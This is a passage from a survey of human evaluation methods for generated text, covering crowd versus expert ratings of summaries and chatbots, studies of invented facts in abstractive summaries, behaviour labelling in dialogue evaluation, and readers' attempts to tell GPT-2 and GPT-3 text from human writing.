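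These weights, 0.3 for content and 0.7 for surface form, become a problem when one system has better content and the other has better prose. A system that is two points better on content and one point worse on surface form loses by 0.1 (0.6 − 0.7). To win, its advantage in content must be more than 2.3 times its disadvantage in surface form. Gillick and Liu's copied news openings were a case of this kind.

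For *SOMOS* (2022), crowd workers rated how natural computer-generated voices sounded. They gave higher scores than an expert did, but their ranking of the systems correlated with the expert's at 0.90. Naturalness is a surface quality of speech that people can judge just by listening, so the workers and the expert were probably responding to much the same thing.

The bias can persist as language models improve, because even systems that all write flawless English can differ in tone and style, which keeps ΔS from being zero. If raters seldom check content, the content term also has little weight. A real difference in accuracy then produces only a small difference in scores, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

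The usual sample sizes are too small for this. In the experiment by Novikova and colleagues, scores on the six-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, and the average scores of competing programs differed by between 0.01 and 0.37. With 100 independent ratings per system, the standard error of such a difference is 1.2 × √(2/100), or 0.17. A study needs a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, here 0.48, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. None of the differences was that large. (Novikova and colleagues had many more ratings than this, and some of their differences were significant.)

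Gehrmann and colleagues report that in machine translation, where the systems are good, direct scoring on a scale from 0 to 100 often placed human translations below machine ones. Direct scoring was long the standard method in the field's annual competition. Experts who marked individual errors put the human translations first. Gehrmann and colleagues also distinguish between selecting the best system and finding out how good it is. A ranking only does the first, so a system could correctly rank first even if every system in the comparison, including that one, gave a wrong date in half of its texts.

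## 2019–2025: fluent summaries with invented facts

The copying program in Gillick and Liu's experiment could leave out important news but could hardly invent any. In the late 2010s researchers moved from extractive systems, which select sentences from the source, to abstractive neural systems, which compose a summary word by word and can invent facts. An abstractive system learns from articles paired with human-written summaries, and its training rewards it for predicting the words of the human summary, whether or not the article supports them. It can therefore become better at writing sentences that resemble news than at reporting what the article said.

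Steen and Markert (2021) found that many recent systems wrote too fluently for raters to tell them apart by fluency, so they chose coherence and repetition for the rating experiments in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*.

### Two kinds of unsupported statement

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the new systems made things up. It used 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset, where the human summary is the journalist's opening sentence, separated from the rest of the article. Four neural systems each wrote a one-sentence summary of every article. Three annotators, trained in two pilot rounds, then compared each summary with its article and marked any words the article did not support. They had firm instructions to ignore the quality of the writing.

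One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A system's summary of it began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office, but it never says he had held it, and it names Boris Johnson as the current mayor. Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, meaning that the summary misrepresents information in its source. Another system wrote about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel appears nowhere in the article, so this is an extrinsic hallucination, or information that the source does not contain. Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. The journalist's own summary sentence correctly dated the election to 2016, although the rest of the article did not give the year.

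The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked. For the last column, annotators also checked the unsupported statements against Wikipedia and web searches.

| Who wrote the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
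| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| Transformer | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| Transformer pretrained on other text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| The journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

Even the best system wrote something unsupported in nearly three-quarters of its summaries, and more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. These figures are conservative because all three annotators had to agree. Of the 2,000 system summaries, 1,869 were fact-checked because they had at least one mark, so even trained annotators must have disagreed about a few hundred.

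The journalists' high rate of 76.9% comes from how the dataset was built. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as its summary, and that sentence often gives details that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that those details were true. Systems trained on such pairs learn to include details that the article does not mention, so XSum probably encourages invention more than most datasets do.

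ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the human-written one. Its correlation with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness was below 0.2, so detecting the invented names depended on the human raters.

### Few studies asked raters about faithfulness

Researchers rarely asked raters whether a summary was faithful to its source. Steen and Markert found 105 papers from 2017 to 2019 that presented a new summarizer. Of these, 58 included a new human comparison of systems, with 95 separate rating studies in total. Raters judged content in 65 of the studies and fluency in 34, but faithfulness in only eight, which came from six papers. The content questions usually concerned informativeness, coverage, focus or relevance, and a summary can do well on all of these while getting a name wrong.

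Crowd workers rated the summaries in 49 of the studies, but only six of these reported their full design, including the total number of workers and how the researchers divided the summaries among them. Readers need these details to interpret a significance test. The usual tests treat every score as independent, but a worker who likes one system's style will favour it in every summary. Steen and Markert simulated equally good systems and found that ignoring this dependence could produce up to eight times as many false positives as the test is meant to allow.

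Interest in faithfulness has grown since then. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) reviewed the collections of human judgments that researchers use to validate automatic measures. A measure is judged by how well its scores match the human ones, so making the same mistakes as the raters can improve its result. Of the 15 collections listed, 12 cover faithfulness or something close to it, and nine of those cover nothing else.

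The definitions still differ, though. One collection also asks whether the summary reproduces all the facts, while another ignores personal and social statements. Most of the source texts are news, and results may not apply to other subjects. Dai and colleagues cite a comparison in which two families of automatic measures correlated with human judgments at 0.45 to 0.59 on news and at −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. Speed is one reason researchers keep using crowds. In an example Dai and colleagues give, five crowd annotators supplied 7,000 judgments in one day, whereas three students needed about ten days for 4,200.

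### Experts and crowd workers score the same news summaries

The largest direct comparison of crowd and expert ratings is in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Sixteen neural systems summarized 100 news articles, and five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5. The experts had all written about summarization, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The workers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate. Unlike Gillick and Liu's workers, they could see the source article.

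Crowd workers and experts scored each summary on four qualities: coherence, consistency with the article, fluency of the individual sentences, and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for each summary and found a correlation close to zero between the workers' averages and the experts'.

Their examples include three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace:

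| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| States that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but contains "caught on camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The workers gave the accurate but clumsy summary a lower score for consistency than the one that said a manhole cover had made a film. Fabbri and colleagues think the workers mistook the repetition for a factual problem. In another example, a human-written summary of a football story ended by inviting readers to click for more Manchester United news. The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance, while the crowd gave it 4.4.

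These cases are hand-picked, and the near-zero correlation is hard to explain by surface form alone, because workers who judged only the English should still have agreed with the experts about fluency. Fabbri and colleagues noticed that the crowd's scores followed much the same pattern on all four qualities, and suggest that a general impression of the summary influenced each score. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports agreement of about zero in earlier trials with the same four qualities, apparently because annotators could not keep them apart. The study kept only coherence and consistency.

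The expert scores should be read with some caution too. In the first round the experts' alpha was 0.41, lower than the workers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which experts could see their colleagues' scores and reconsidered any of their own that were far from them. Some of that rise probably came from experts correcting oversights, and some may have come from experts moving towards the majority.

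The systems also varied little in consistency. All of them had trained on the CNN/DailyMail dataset, where neural summarizers copy much of their wording from the article, and the experts gave 12 of them an average consistency score above 4.8 out of 5. A correlation is usually low when most of the true scores are nearly equal. That cannot be the whole explanation, because average coherence varied more, from 2.28 to 4.18.

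### A German study in which the crowd did well

Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, got a much better result. They used 50 summaries of posts from a Deutsche Telekom customer forum, each answering a customer's question. Workers had to pass a German test and then a test with deliberately good and bad summaries, and the researchers discarded answers given in under 90 seconds. Twenty-four workers scored each summary. Their average scores correlated with those of two experts, master's students in linguistics, at 0.73 for overall quality, 0.83 for structure and coherence, and 0.62 for how much of the posts' information the summary kept.

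Part of the improvement came from using more raters per summary. In *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (2021), Iskender, Polzehl and Möller compared two rounds of crowd scores with three workers per summary. The correlation between rounds ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75, depending on which three workers they drew from the later round. Scores from two groups of 12 workers correlated at 0.87 on overall quality, and the researchers recommend about ten workers per summary.

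Agreement was also easier because Iskender and colleagues had picked five summaries from each of ten quality levels, from very bad to very good. Any two groups are more likely to rank such a varied set in the same order than Fabbri's summaries, which were mostly accurate.

At first, the experts were no more consistent than Fabbri's. They gave the same overall score to 54% of the summaries before meeting to discuss their disagreements, and to 82% afterward. On a later set of machine-made summaries, agreement rose from 22% to 85%. Much of these raters' expertise may therefore have come from the chance to agree on what the questions meant, which crowd workers almost never get.

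The German result provides very little evidence about invented facts. All the summaries consisted of sentences copied from the posts, and none of the nine questions asked whether a summary was faithful. Workers answered six of them, including the one on overall quality, without seeing the posts. The study shows that a large, screened crowd can rate the readability and usefulness of short extractive summaries. Its results were generally weaker when the posts were longer or harder to read.

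### Choosing the best and worst of four

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked whether a different format would make crowd judgments of factual consistency more reliable. Workers on Mechanical Turk read an article and four machine summaries of it. In one version, they rated each summary's consistency with the article from 1 to 5. In the other, called best-worst scaling, they picked only the most and least consistent summaries.

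Tang and colleagues used alpha to measure how much raters agreed on individual summaries. They also split the judgments into two halves and correlated the systems' scores between the halves to see whether a repeat of the study would give similar results.

| Dataset | Format | Alpha | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 |
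| XSum | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| XSum | Best and worst | 0.25 | 0.90 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the workers gave many summaries a 4 or a 5, so the ratings hardly separated the systems. Asking workers to choose between summaries showed differences that the ratings had missed. The XSum summaries varied more, and both rating and choosing worked. When 43 workers repeated their task a week later, their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points, while the best and worst systems on CNN/DailyMail were only 0.16 points apart.

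Like any ranking, best-worst scaling does not show whether the winning summary is free of inventions. Tang and colleagues also had no expert scores with which to check the workers' accuracy. There is some reason to think the workers were too harsh on accurate summaries. They gave BART, one of the systems, an average of 4.02 for factual consistency on CNN/DailyMail, while Fabbri's experts gave it 4.94. (The articles were different, so the comparison is rough.)

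### Twelve workers out of 200

Finding better workers might help. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers who already had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. After some training, the workers read three articles, each with a summary, and answered yes or no on six qualities, including faithfulness. To continue, they had to match the researchers' answers with at most one mistake. Those who passed took an endurance test, scoring 40 summaries for how well they captured the important information.

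| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Began the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed its attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake | 26 |
| Finished the endurance test | 12 |

The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found. The qualification test paid $1, which worked out to $2 an hour, so some people may not have thought it worth much care. Seven of the 26 never started the endurance test, and another seven gave up partway.

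The 12 selected workers were invited to a final task, and eight completed it. They compared summaries with a human-written one and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in each text appeared in the other. They agreed with each other far more (alpha of 0.53) than 276 workers who had not gone through the selection (0.08).

Zhang and colleagues then compared a sample of 50 answers with those of experts. The selected workers' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That range covers everything from clear disagreement to fairly good agreement, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the result. The experts' answers were not arbitrary, since scores from the 2023 model GPT-4 correlated with theirs at 0.83 on the same sample. The selection process reliably found people who agreed with one another, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge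 that it did not guarantee correct answers.

### Checking one fact at a time

Another approach is to give raters less to decide. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) has annotators split a human-written reference summary into small statements called atomic content units, then check whether the system's summary contains each one. The score is the fraction of units found.

Suppose the reference summary of the palace story yields four units: a guard slipped, he slipped on a manhole cover, it happened outside Buckingham Palace, and a tourist filmed it. A system generates the summary "A guard slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace and broke his leg." This contains three of the four units, so it scores 0.75. Two annotators will probably agree on whether the summary mentions a tourist, though they could easily disagree on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for relevance.

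*PreSumm* (2025), which uses the resulting dataset, reports that agreement improved and that the dataset contains over 22,000 scored summaries, written by 28 systems for 2,500 news articles and chat conversations. The lists are short, with about 11 units per CNN/DailyMail article and five per XSum article, but someone has to write each one before checking can begin.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* also compared this method with looser ones and found that annotators' overall ratings partly reflected preferences they had regardless of the article's content. A rater who likes a certain kind of summary can give it a high score on a five-point scale without reading the article closely. That preference has much less influence on the answer to a question about a single fact.

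But the invented detail about the guard's broken leg had no effect on the score because the method, like the older Pyramid score, measures only how much of the important information a summary includes. Catching inventions requires the reverse procedure, which is to split the system's summary into statements and look for each one in the source. That is more work for the rater, who must search a whole article instead of a sentence or two.

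### False alarms in long hotel descriptions

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked crowd workers to check hotel "highlights", short texts that the travel company trivago generates from longer descriptions with a language model. On Prolific, 124 native English speakers compared 496 highlights with the descriptions and marked any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. The researchers ran three pilot studies, paid £8 an hour plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing two attention checks, and spent almost £800 in total.

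The checks were meant to be easy, but only 24% of the workers passed. One check was a highlight that described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

Workers also marked many errors that were not there. Specialists at the company reviewed 60 of the marks, 20 for each type of error, and found no error in 32, so precision in this sample was 47%. False marks were more common with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a statement as an error when they could not quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function. Nobody listed the errors that workers missed, so recall is unknown, but the Hudson River example suggests that it was not high.

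The researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine longer inputs with potentially subjective judgments. Task difficulty probably matters as well as length. For an earlier set of 120 highlights, annotators only had to choose a category for the whole text, and roughly two-thirds passed a check containing a similarly obvious invented fact.

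## 2019–2023: what ratings of dialogue systems miss

Unlike a hotel highlight, which can be checked against the description it came from, a chatbot's small talk has no source text, so a rater can only compare it with common knowledge and the chatbot's earlier messages. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) include a trial chat in which the user mentions a gathering of church friends. BlenderBot 2, a Facebook chatbot from 2021, replies that it hasn't been to church in a long time. In a later message, it doubts that it has ever been to a service. Both replies are friendly and grammatical, and each would be acceptable on its own, so a rater has to remember the first while reading the second to notice the contradiction.

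### What researchers asked raters to judge

Most evaluations of the time could not have revealed this fault. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) reviewed 20 papers on chatbots for open-ended conversation, nearly all from 2018 and 2019. In 16 of them, raters read an excerpt from a conversation with a single machine-written reply at the end. A system that writes only one reply has no earlier replies to contradict or repeat. Raters chatted with the system themselves in only two papers.

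The names of the qualities were as unreliable in dialogue evaluation as in the rest of text generation. The papers used 21 names, and 11 of these appeared only once. One defined "consistency" as whether a reply was fluent and grammatical, and another defined "appropriateness" as a combination of grammar, topic and logic. Nine papers rated fluency, on scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

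Finch and Choi merged the overlapping names for dialogue qualities into eight: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity (moving the conversation to new topics) and overall quality. Some of the definitions are still loose. For instance, they define an engaging reply as one that is "engaging to user" and serves the user's goals in the conversation.

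Only two of the 20 papers had asked about factual correctness, and Finch and Choi left it out of their eight qualities because they wanted ones that apply to every chatbot, including those not meant to supply facts. That is reasonable for small talk. But the informativeness score depends on whether information is new and specific, not on whether it is true, so a chatbot that invents dates could score well on all eight.

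### Rating a reply, a conversation or a pair

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared the main rating formats on the same chatbots. A crowd worker played an assigned character and exchanged six messages with a bot. In one format, the worker marked after each reply whether it was engaging, humanlike or interesting, and then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In another, two bots each offered a reply at every turn, and the conversation continued with the reply the worker chose. In a third, workers read two finished conversations and picked the better speaker.

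The comparisons all tested Facebook's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), which the researchers expected to win, against one of three alternatives. The first was the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens, or word pieces. The second was a much smaller version, and the third was trained on Reddit posts but not on the conversations used to refine BlenderBot. The table gives the range of BlenderBot's win rates on three questions, about preference, humanness and interestingness.

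| How the opponent differed | Choose a reply each turn | Choose between conversations | Mark each reply | Rate the conversation 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74–84% | 77–85% | 52–60% | 58–65% |
| 90 million parameters | 49–55% | 56–61% | 52–59% | 60–66% |
| Reddit training only | 85–93% | 54–70% | 60–64% | 70–73% |

No rating format was best at everything. Workers strongly favoured longer replies when they could see both bots' writing, but much less strongly when they saw one bot at a time. Smith and colleagues suspect the difference in length is more obvious side by side. Because length is a surface feature, a format can clearly separate two systems without measuring their content.

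The Reddit bot's replies often made little sense in context. Workers rejected them during a conversation when a better reply was available. Workers who read the finished conversations minded far less, and on humanness they chose BlenderBot only 54% of the time. Smith and colleagues attribute this to nonsense being more noticeable to the person it is addressed to.

These percentages overstate how well the reply-by-reply formats work. For those formats, Smith and colleagues dropped the opening replies and counted the bot that won more of the remaining ones as the winner of the conversation, because this separated the bots best. When every reply counts equally, the preference for BlenderBot over the Reddit bot falls from 93% to 80%. They also measured success by how often the expected bot won, and did not count the errors in the conversations.

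When workers rated a whole conversation, their marks for the later replies predicted their final score better than their marks for the earlier ones did, which suggests that they remembered the end best. They could forget an early contradiction even in a chat this short.

### Showing raters a reference answer

Researchers sometimes show raters a reference answer with a score attached, so that everyone uses the scale the same way. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested this on replies to 50 Reddit conversations, with 40 Mechanical Turk workers per rating format. Some workers rated readability and coherence on a six-point scale. Others saw a human reply with a score of 100 and scored the machine replies relative to it, from 0 to 999.

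The reference made the workers more consistent. Their intra-class correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.95 for readability and from 0.83 to 0.92 for coherence. But the correlation between readability and coherence scores also rose, from 0.1 to 0.79. Someone who checked only agreement would prefer the version with the reference, even though its coherence scores added little information beyond its readability scores.

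Santhanam and Shaikh suspected anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested for it by randomly assigning 77 workers to four groups. Two groups saw a human reply scored at 100, and two saw no reference. Within each pair, one group answered both questions on the same screen and the other on separate screens.

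When workers rated readability and coherence on one screen, the average score was 58.9 without the reference and 72.9 with it. On separate screens, the average rose from 61.3 to 69.0. On the shared screen, readability scores rose more (from 65.0 to 83.1) than coherence scores (from 52.9 to 62.7). Agreement on coherence rose most when workers rated it on its own screen, where the intra-class correlation was 0.15 without the reference and 0.73 with it.

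It is unclear how much of this shift is bias. Workers saw the number and the human reply together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the useful information in the reply. Some of the shift may be better calibration, since workers with no reference had little idea what a 60 meant. Attaching different numbers to the same human reply would be a better test.

Like general leniency, an equal shift for every system leaves the ranking alone, but scores from studies with different references are not comparable.

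### Labelling what the chatbot did

Finch, Finch and Choi's method, ABC-Eval, replaced the score with yes-or-no questions about each reply. Its 16 labels cover specific behaviours, such as contradicting oneself, contradicting the user, stating a false fact, breaching common sense, ignoring the user and showing empathy. In the church conversation, a rater would mark the later message as a self-contradiction, whatever they thought of the chat as a whole.

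The study covered 400 conversations of about 30 messages each, between 46 students and four chatbots: BlenderBot 2, another BlenderBot adapted to avoid contradictions, Emora, and BART-FiD-RAG, which looks up information before replying. Raters labelled the conversations in eight small tasks. For each task, they practised on three specially written conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes, and had to label nearly every reply correctly in the last one.

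Too few Mechanical Turk workers passed this training, so the researchers used the annotation company SurgeHQ, which selected 125 workers with good records. The workers earned about $20 an hour. The results therefore show what trained and selected crowd workers can do.

For 100 of the conversations, a second worker repeated the labelling. Finch and colleagues found higher agreement on most of the behaviour labels than on most ordinary ratings, but they present the figures for individual labels only in a chart. They do give exact figures for their pilots. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, give them for the SurgeHQ workers' ordinary ratings of the eight qualities:

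| Method | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Rating a conversation from 1 to 5 | 0.13–0.41 |
| Choosing between two conversations | 0.10–0.51 |
| Behaviour labels, second and third pilots | 0.43–0.50 |

The comparison is loose because the pilots used students and different conversations. The effects of format and training are also hard to separate, since the researchers describe practice sessions only for the behaviour labels. Still, the pilots suggest that smaller tasks improve agreement. In the first pilot, annotators tracked up to nine labels at once and reached an alpha of only 0.18. Among graduate-level annotators, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50 when each task had at most four labels.

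The labels exposed a good many errors:

| Fault | Share of chatbot replies |
|---|---|
| Breach of common sense | 15–20% |
| Irrelevant material | 10–20% |
| Ignoring the user | about 10% |
| Lack of empathy or misread emotion | 5–15% |
| Contradiction or needless repetition | about 5% |
| Meaning hard to make out | under 1% |

A chatbot wrote about 15 of the 30 messages in a typical conversation, so the conversation contained two or three breaches of common sense. Yet in an earlier trial, students who chatted with the same four bots rated their quality at 3.3 to 4.1 out of 5 on average. From those ratings alone, a researcher could tell that the bots were passable but not what was wrong with them.

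The labels were also better at telling the bots apart. With 32 conversations per bot, the false-fact label found a statistically significant difference in all six pairings of the four bots, and the self-contradiction label in five. Ratings of consistency for the whole conversation separated two pairs, and ratings of overall quality only one. (The label for breaches of common sense also separated only two, perhaps because all four bots committed so many.)

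Finch and colleagues tested how well each label predicted students' quality ratings of their own conversations. The labels for using facts, correctly or incorrectly, predicted the ratings poorly. Breaches of common sense were among the strongest predictors, and contradictions and repetition also mattered. So these users did respond to content, mainly to faults they could recognise without looking anything up. False facts may have predicted the ratings poorly partly because they were rare, appearing in under 1% of BlenderBot 2's replies.

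That figure may be too low. Labelling facts paid $1.96 per conversation, which at $20 an hour allows about six minutes. Raters could look up only a few claims in that time, and the labels' recall is unknown.

Labelling a conversation with the recommended set of labels also took longer, at a median of 15 minutes, compared with under three minutes for all eight ratings of a whole conversation. The researchers still recommend the ordinary rating for measuring overall quality, and the labels for finding out what is wrong.

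### When the user's impression is the right measure

All this assumes that a chatbot's errors matter even if the user enjoyed the conversation. Finch and Choi argue for relying on the user's judgment, because casual conversation aims at a natural social exchange and an outsider can only guess whether it succeeded. One of the two researchers rated 100 conversations from a competition for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, and agreement with the users' own ratings was low, with a kappa of 0.13 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance). The researcher gave 56 of the conversations a 1 or a 2, while the users gave such scores to 40. The researcher's scores are therefore the wrong ones to use for learning whether people liked the chat.

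The argument is weaker for qualities that don't depend on taste. Users can best say whether a chat was fun, but they have no special authority on whether the chatbot contradicted itself. In their 2023 comparison, Finch and colleagues asked chatbot developers and students who had not taken part to rate the same conversations. On consistency, the outside students and the SurgeHQ workers came closest to each other in how far apart they placed the bots. The researchers think outsiders judge such qualities better because they have no emotional stake in the conversation.

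It fails once the user relies on what the chatbot says or asks it to do something. The false-fact result already suggests this, since a user can enjoy a conversation and come away misinformed. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested AI agents using software tools to carry out requests over several turns. Ranking the agents by dialogue quality gave quite a different order from ranking them by task success (a rank correlation of 0.23), and every agent completed fewer than two in five dialogues. A language model gave both scores, though it agreed moderately well with human raters on quality and better on success.

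In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators judged whether real conversations with chatbots had reached completion, and their kappa was only 0.25. They mostly disagreed about conversations with no task to complete, such as those in which the user said hello and the chatbot asked how it could help. The user's impression may be all there is to measure in these conversations.

### Newer chatbots

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) adapted the ABC-Eval labels to conversations in six languages between eight chatbots and a language model playing the user. The chatbots were small and medium-sized open models from 2024, well behind the best of 2026. In the first round of labelling, GPT-4.1 marked 2.7% of the best chatbot's conversations as containing false information. This rate is per conversation, so it can't be compared with the earlier rates per reply.

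Professional annotators then labelled 600 of the conversations. They agreed more than 95% of the time when labelling false facts and more than 74% of the time when labelling repetition. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

Raters still disagree a lot when they give ordinary ratings. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports an average alpha of 0.44 for ratings of chatbots that make recommendations, up from 0.33 in an older dataset. "Natural" is no easier to define than "engaging". In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators had an alpha of 0.07 when judging whether simulated users' messages sounded natural. One annotator accepted 12% of the messages and another accepted all of them.

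Some conversations have also become too long for raters to read in full. For *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), two annotators rated the coherence of very long machine-written conversations from 1 to 5. They read only the first 25 turns and selected parts of the rest, so they would miss a contradiction if they skipped either of the conflicting statements.

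## 2021: untrained readers try to tell GPT-3 text from human text

While dialogue researchers were comparing rating scales, others asked readers only whether a person or a machine had written a text. Unlike rating quality, this task has a known right answer, so researchers can easily count how often readers are correct.

### Earlier detection rates

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) asked raters to tell human text from text generated by the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year. Half of the excerpts came from GPT-2 and half from web pages written by people. Raters saw 16 tokens of an excerpt and guessed who wrote it. They then saw more of the text and guessed again, until they had read all 192 tokens.

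Mechanical Turk workers did the task first. Even with the full excerpt, they were right only about half the time, and more than 70% of their "definitely" answers were "human". Ippolito and colleagues then took a group of university students through ten examples, their only training, and gave them the same task. These "expert raters", as the researchers call them, judged 71.4% of the full excerpts correctly.

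On average, pairs of students agreed on only 59% of the excerpts. If each student was right 71.4% of the time and made mistakes independently, pairs would also agree on 59% (0.714² + 0.286²). So there is little sign that the students shared a misconception.

The students' accuracy also depended on how GPT-2 chose its words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and draws one at random, with more likely words drawn more often. The students' accuracy was 64% when the researchers limited the draw to the 40 most likely words, and 77% when the draw excluded only the least likely words, which together held 4% of the probability. The tighter limit removes the odd word choices that readers notice, but it also makes the text overuse common words, which software can detect. A trained detector classified 88% of those excerpts correctly.

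The best-known figure for how well people can spot GPT-3's text comes from OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI's researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had models of eight sizes write articles of about 200 words to go with them. For each model, around 80 people in the United States took a quiz that mixed real and generated articles. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest. The figure for the largest model was also 52% with articles of about 500 words.

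These participants were not simply careless. In a control quiz with deliberately bad machine articles, accuracy was 86%.

The GPT-3 article that fooled the most people was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% of the answers about it were correct. According to the article, the church had split once before, in 1968, when about a tenth of its members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In reality, the Evangelical United Brethren merged with the Methodists that year to form the United Methodist Church. Few readers would know this, and they had instructions not to look anything up.

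The drop from 71% to 52% can't be attributed simply to progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because the 71% came from students who had practised, and untrained workers were already near 50% on the same GPT-2 excerpts. OpenAI's participants had no practice, although they came through Positly, a service that keeps a list of reliable Mechanical Turk workers. They read news instead of assorted web text, and they could answer "I don't know", answers that OpenAI excluded when calculating accuracy. The drop from 76% to 52% within OpenAI's own experiment is better evidence of progress, because the headlines and the format stayed the same.

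### Stories, news and recipes

Clark and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the same way on stories, news and recipes. The human-written stories came from a Reddit forum and all began "Once upon a time". The human-written news came from 15 local American newspapers and the recipes from a large web collection. For each kind of text, the researchers used 50 examples by people, 50 by GPT2-XL (the largest version of GPT-2) and 50 by GPT-3.

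The researchers gave the models three human-written examples to imitate. For news they added the headline and first sentence of a real article, and for recipes a real title and list of ingredients. They cut off every text, human or generated, at the end of the first sentence after 100 words.

Each of the 780 workers judged five texts of one type, some written by people and some by one of the two models, and had to explain their answers. Each combination of model and text type had 130 workers. Across this experiment and the later training experiments, the researchers excluded 18.6% of participants for reasons such as copying their explanation from the text or writing one too vague to interpret.

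| Model | Text | Correct | Agreement (alpha) | Answered "human" | Answered "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Stories | 62% | 0.10 | 55% | 52% |
| GPT-2 | News | 57% | 0.09 | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-2 | Recipes | 55% | 0.03 | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-3 | Stories | 48% | 0.03 | 62% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | News | 51% | 0.05 | 66% | 52% |
| GPT-3 | Recipes | 50% | 0.00 | 66% | 51% |

Overall, workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure is based on 1,950 answers and has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. If workers had any ability to recognise GPT-3's text, it was very small.

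Workers in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two-thirds of the time. That tendency alone would not lower accuracy to 50%, because workers could still have answered "human" more often for human texts than for generated ones. Clark and colleagues' figures imply that workers did this with GPT-2, answering "human" for about 52% of its texts and 68% of the human ones. In the GPT-3 groups, the shares were about 64% and 65%.

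Workers were almost as confident when judging GPT-3 text as GPT-2 text, choosing a "definitely" answer about half the time for both. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* cites studies of generated faces, artworks and poems in which people also scored near chance and were very sure of their answers. Researchers therefore can't use confidence to tell when raters are guessing.

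Most people still find the task hard with newer models. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) collected estimates of people's accuracy from 2025 and 2026 studies. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above chance.

### What workers said about their answers

To learn what the workers had paid attention to, Clark and colleagues took 150 explanations from the GPT-3 groups, one from each of 50 workers for each type of text. Two of the researchers labelled the explanations and could give each one several labels. Form accounted for 47% of the labels, content for 25%, and beliefs about what machines can do for 28%. Workers mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation in 45 of the 150 explanations, and style or tone in 24.

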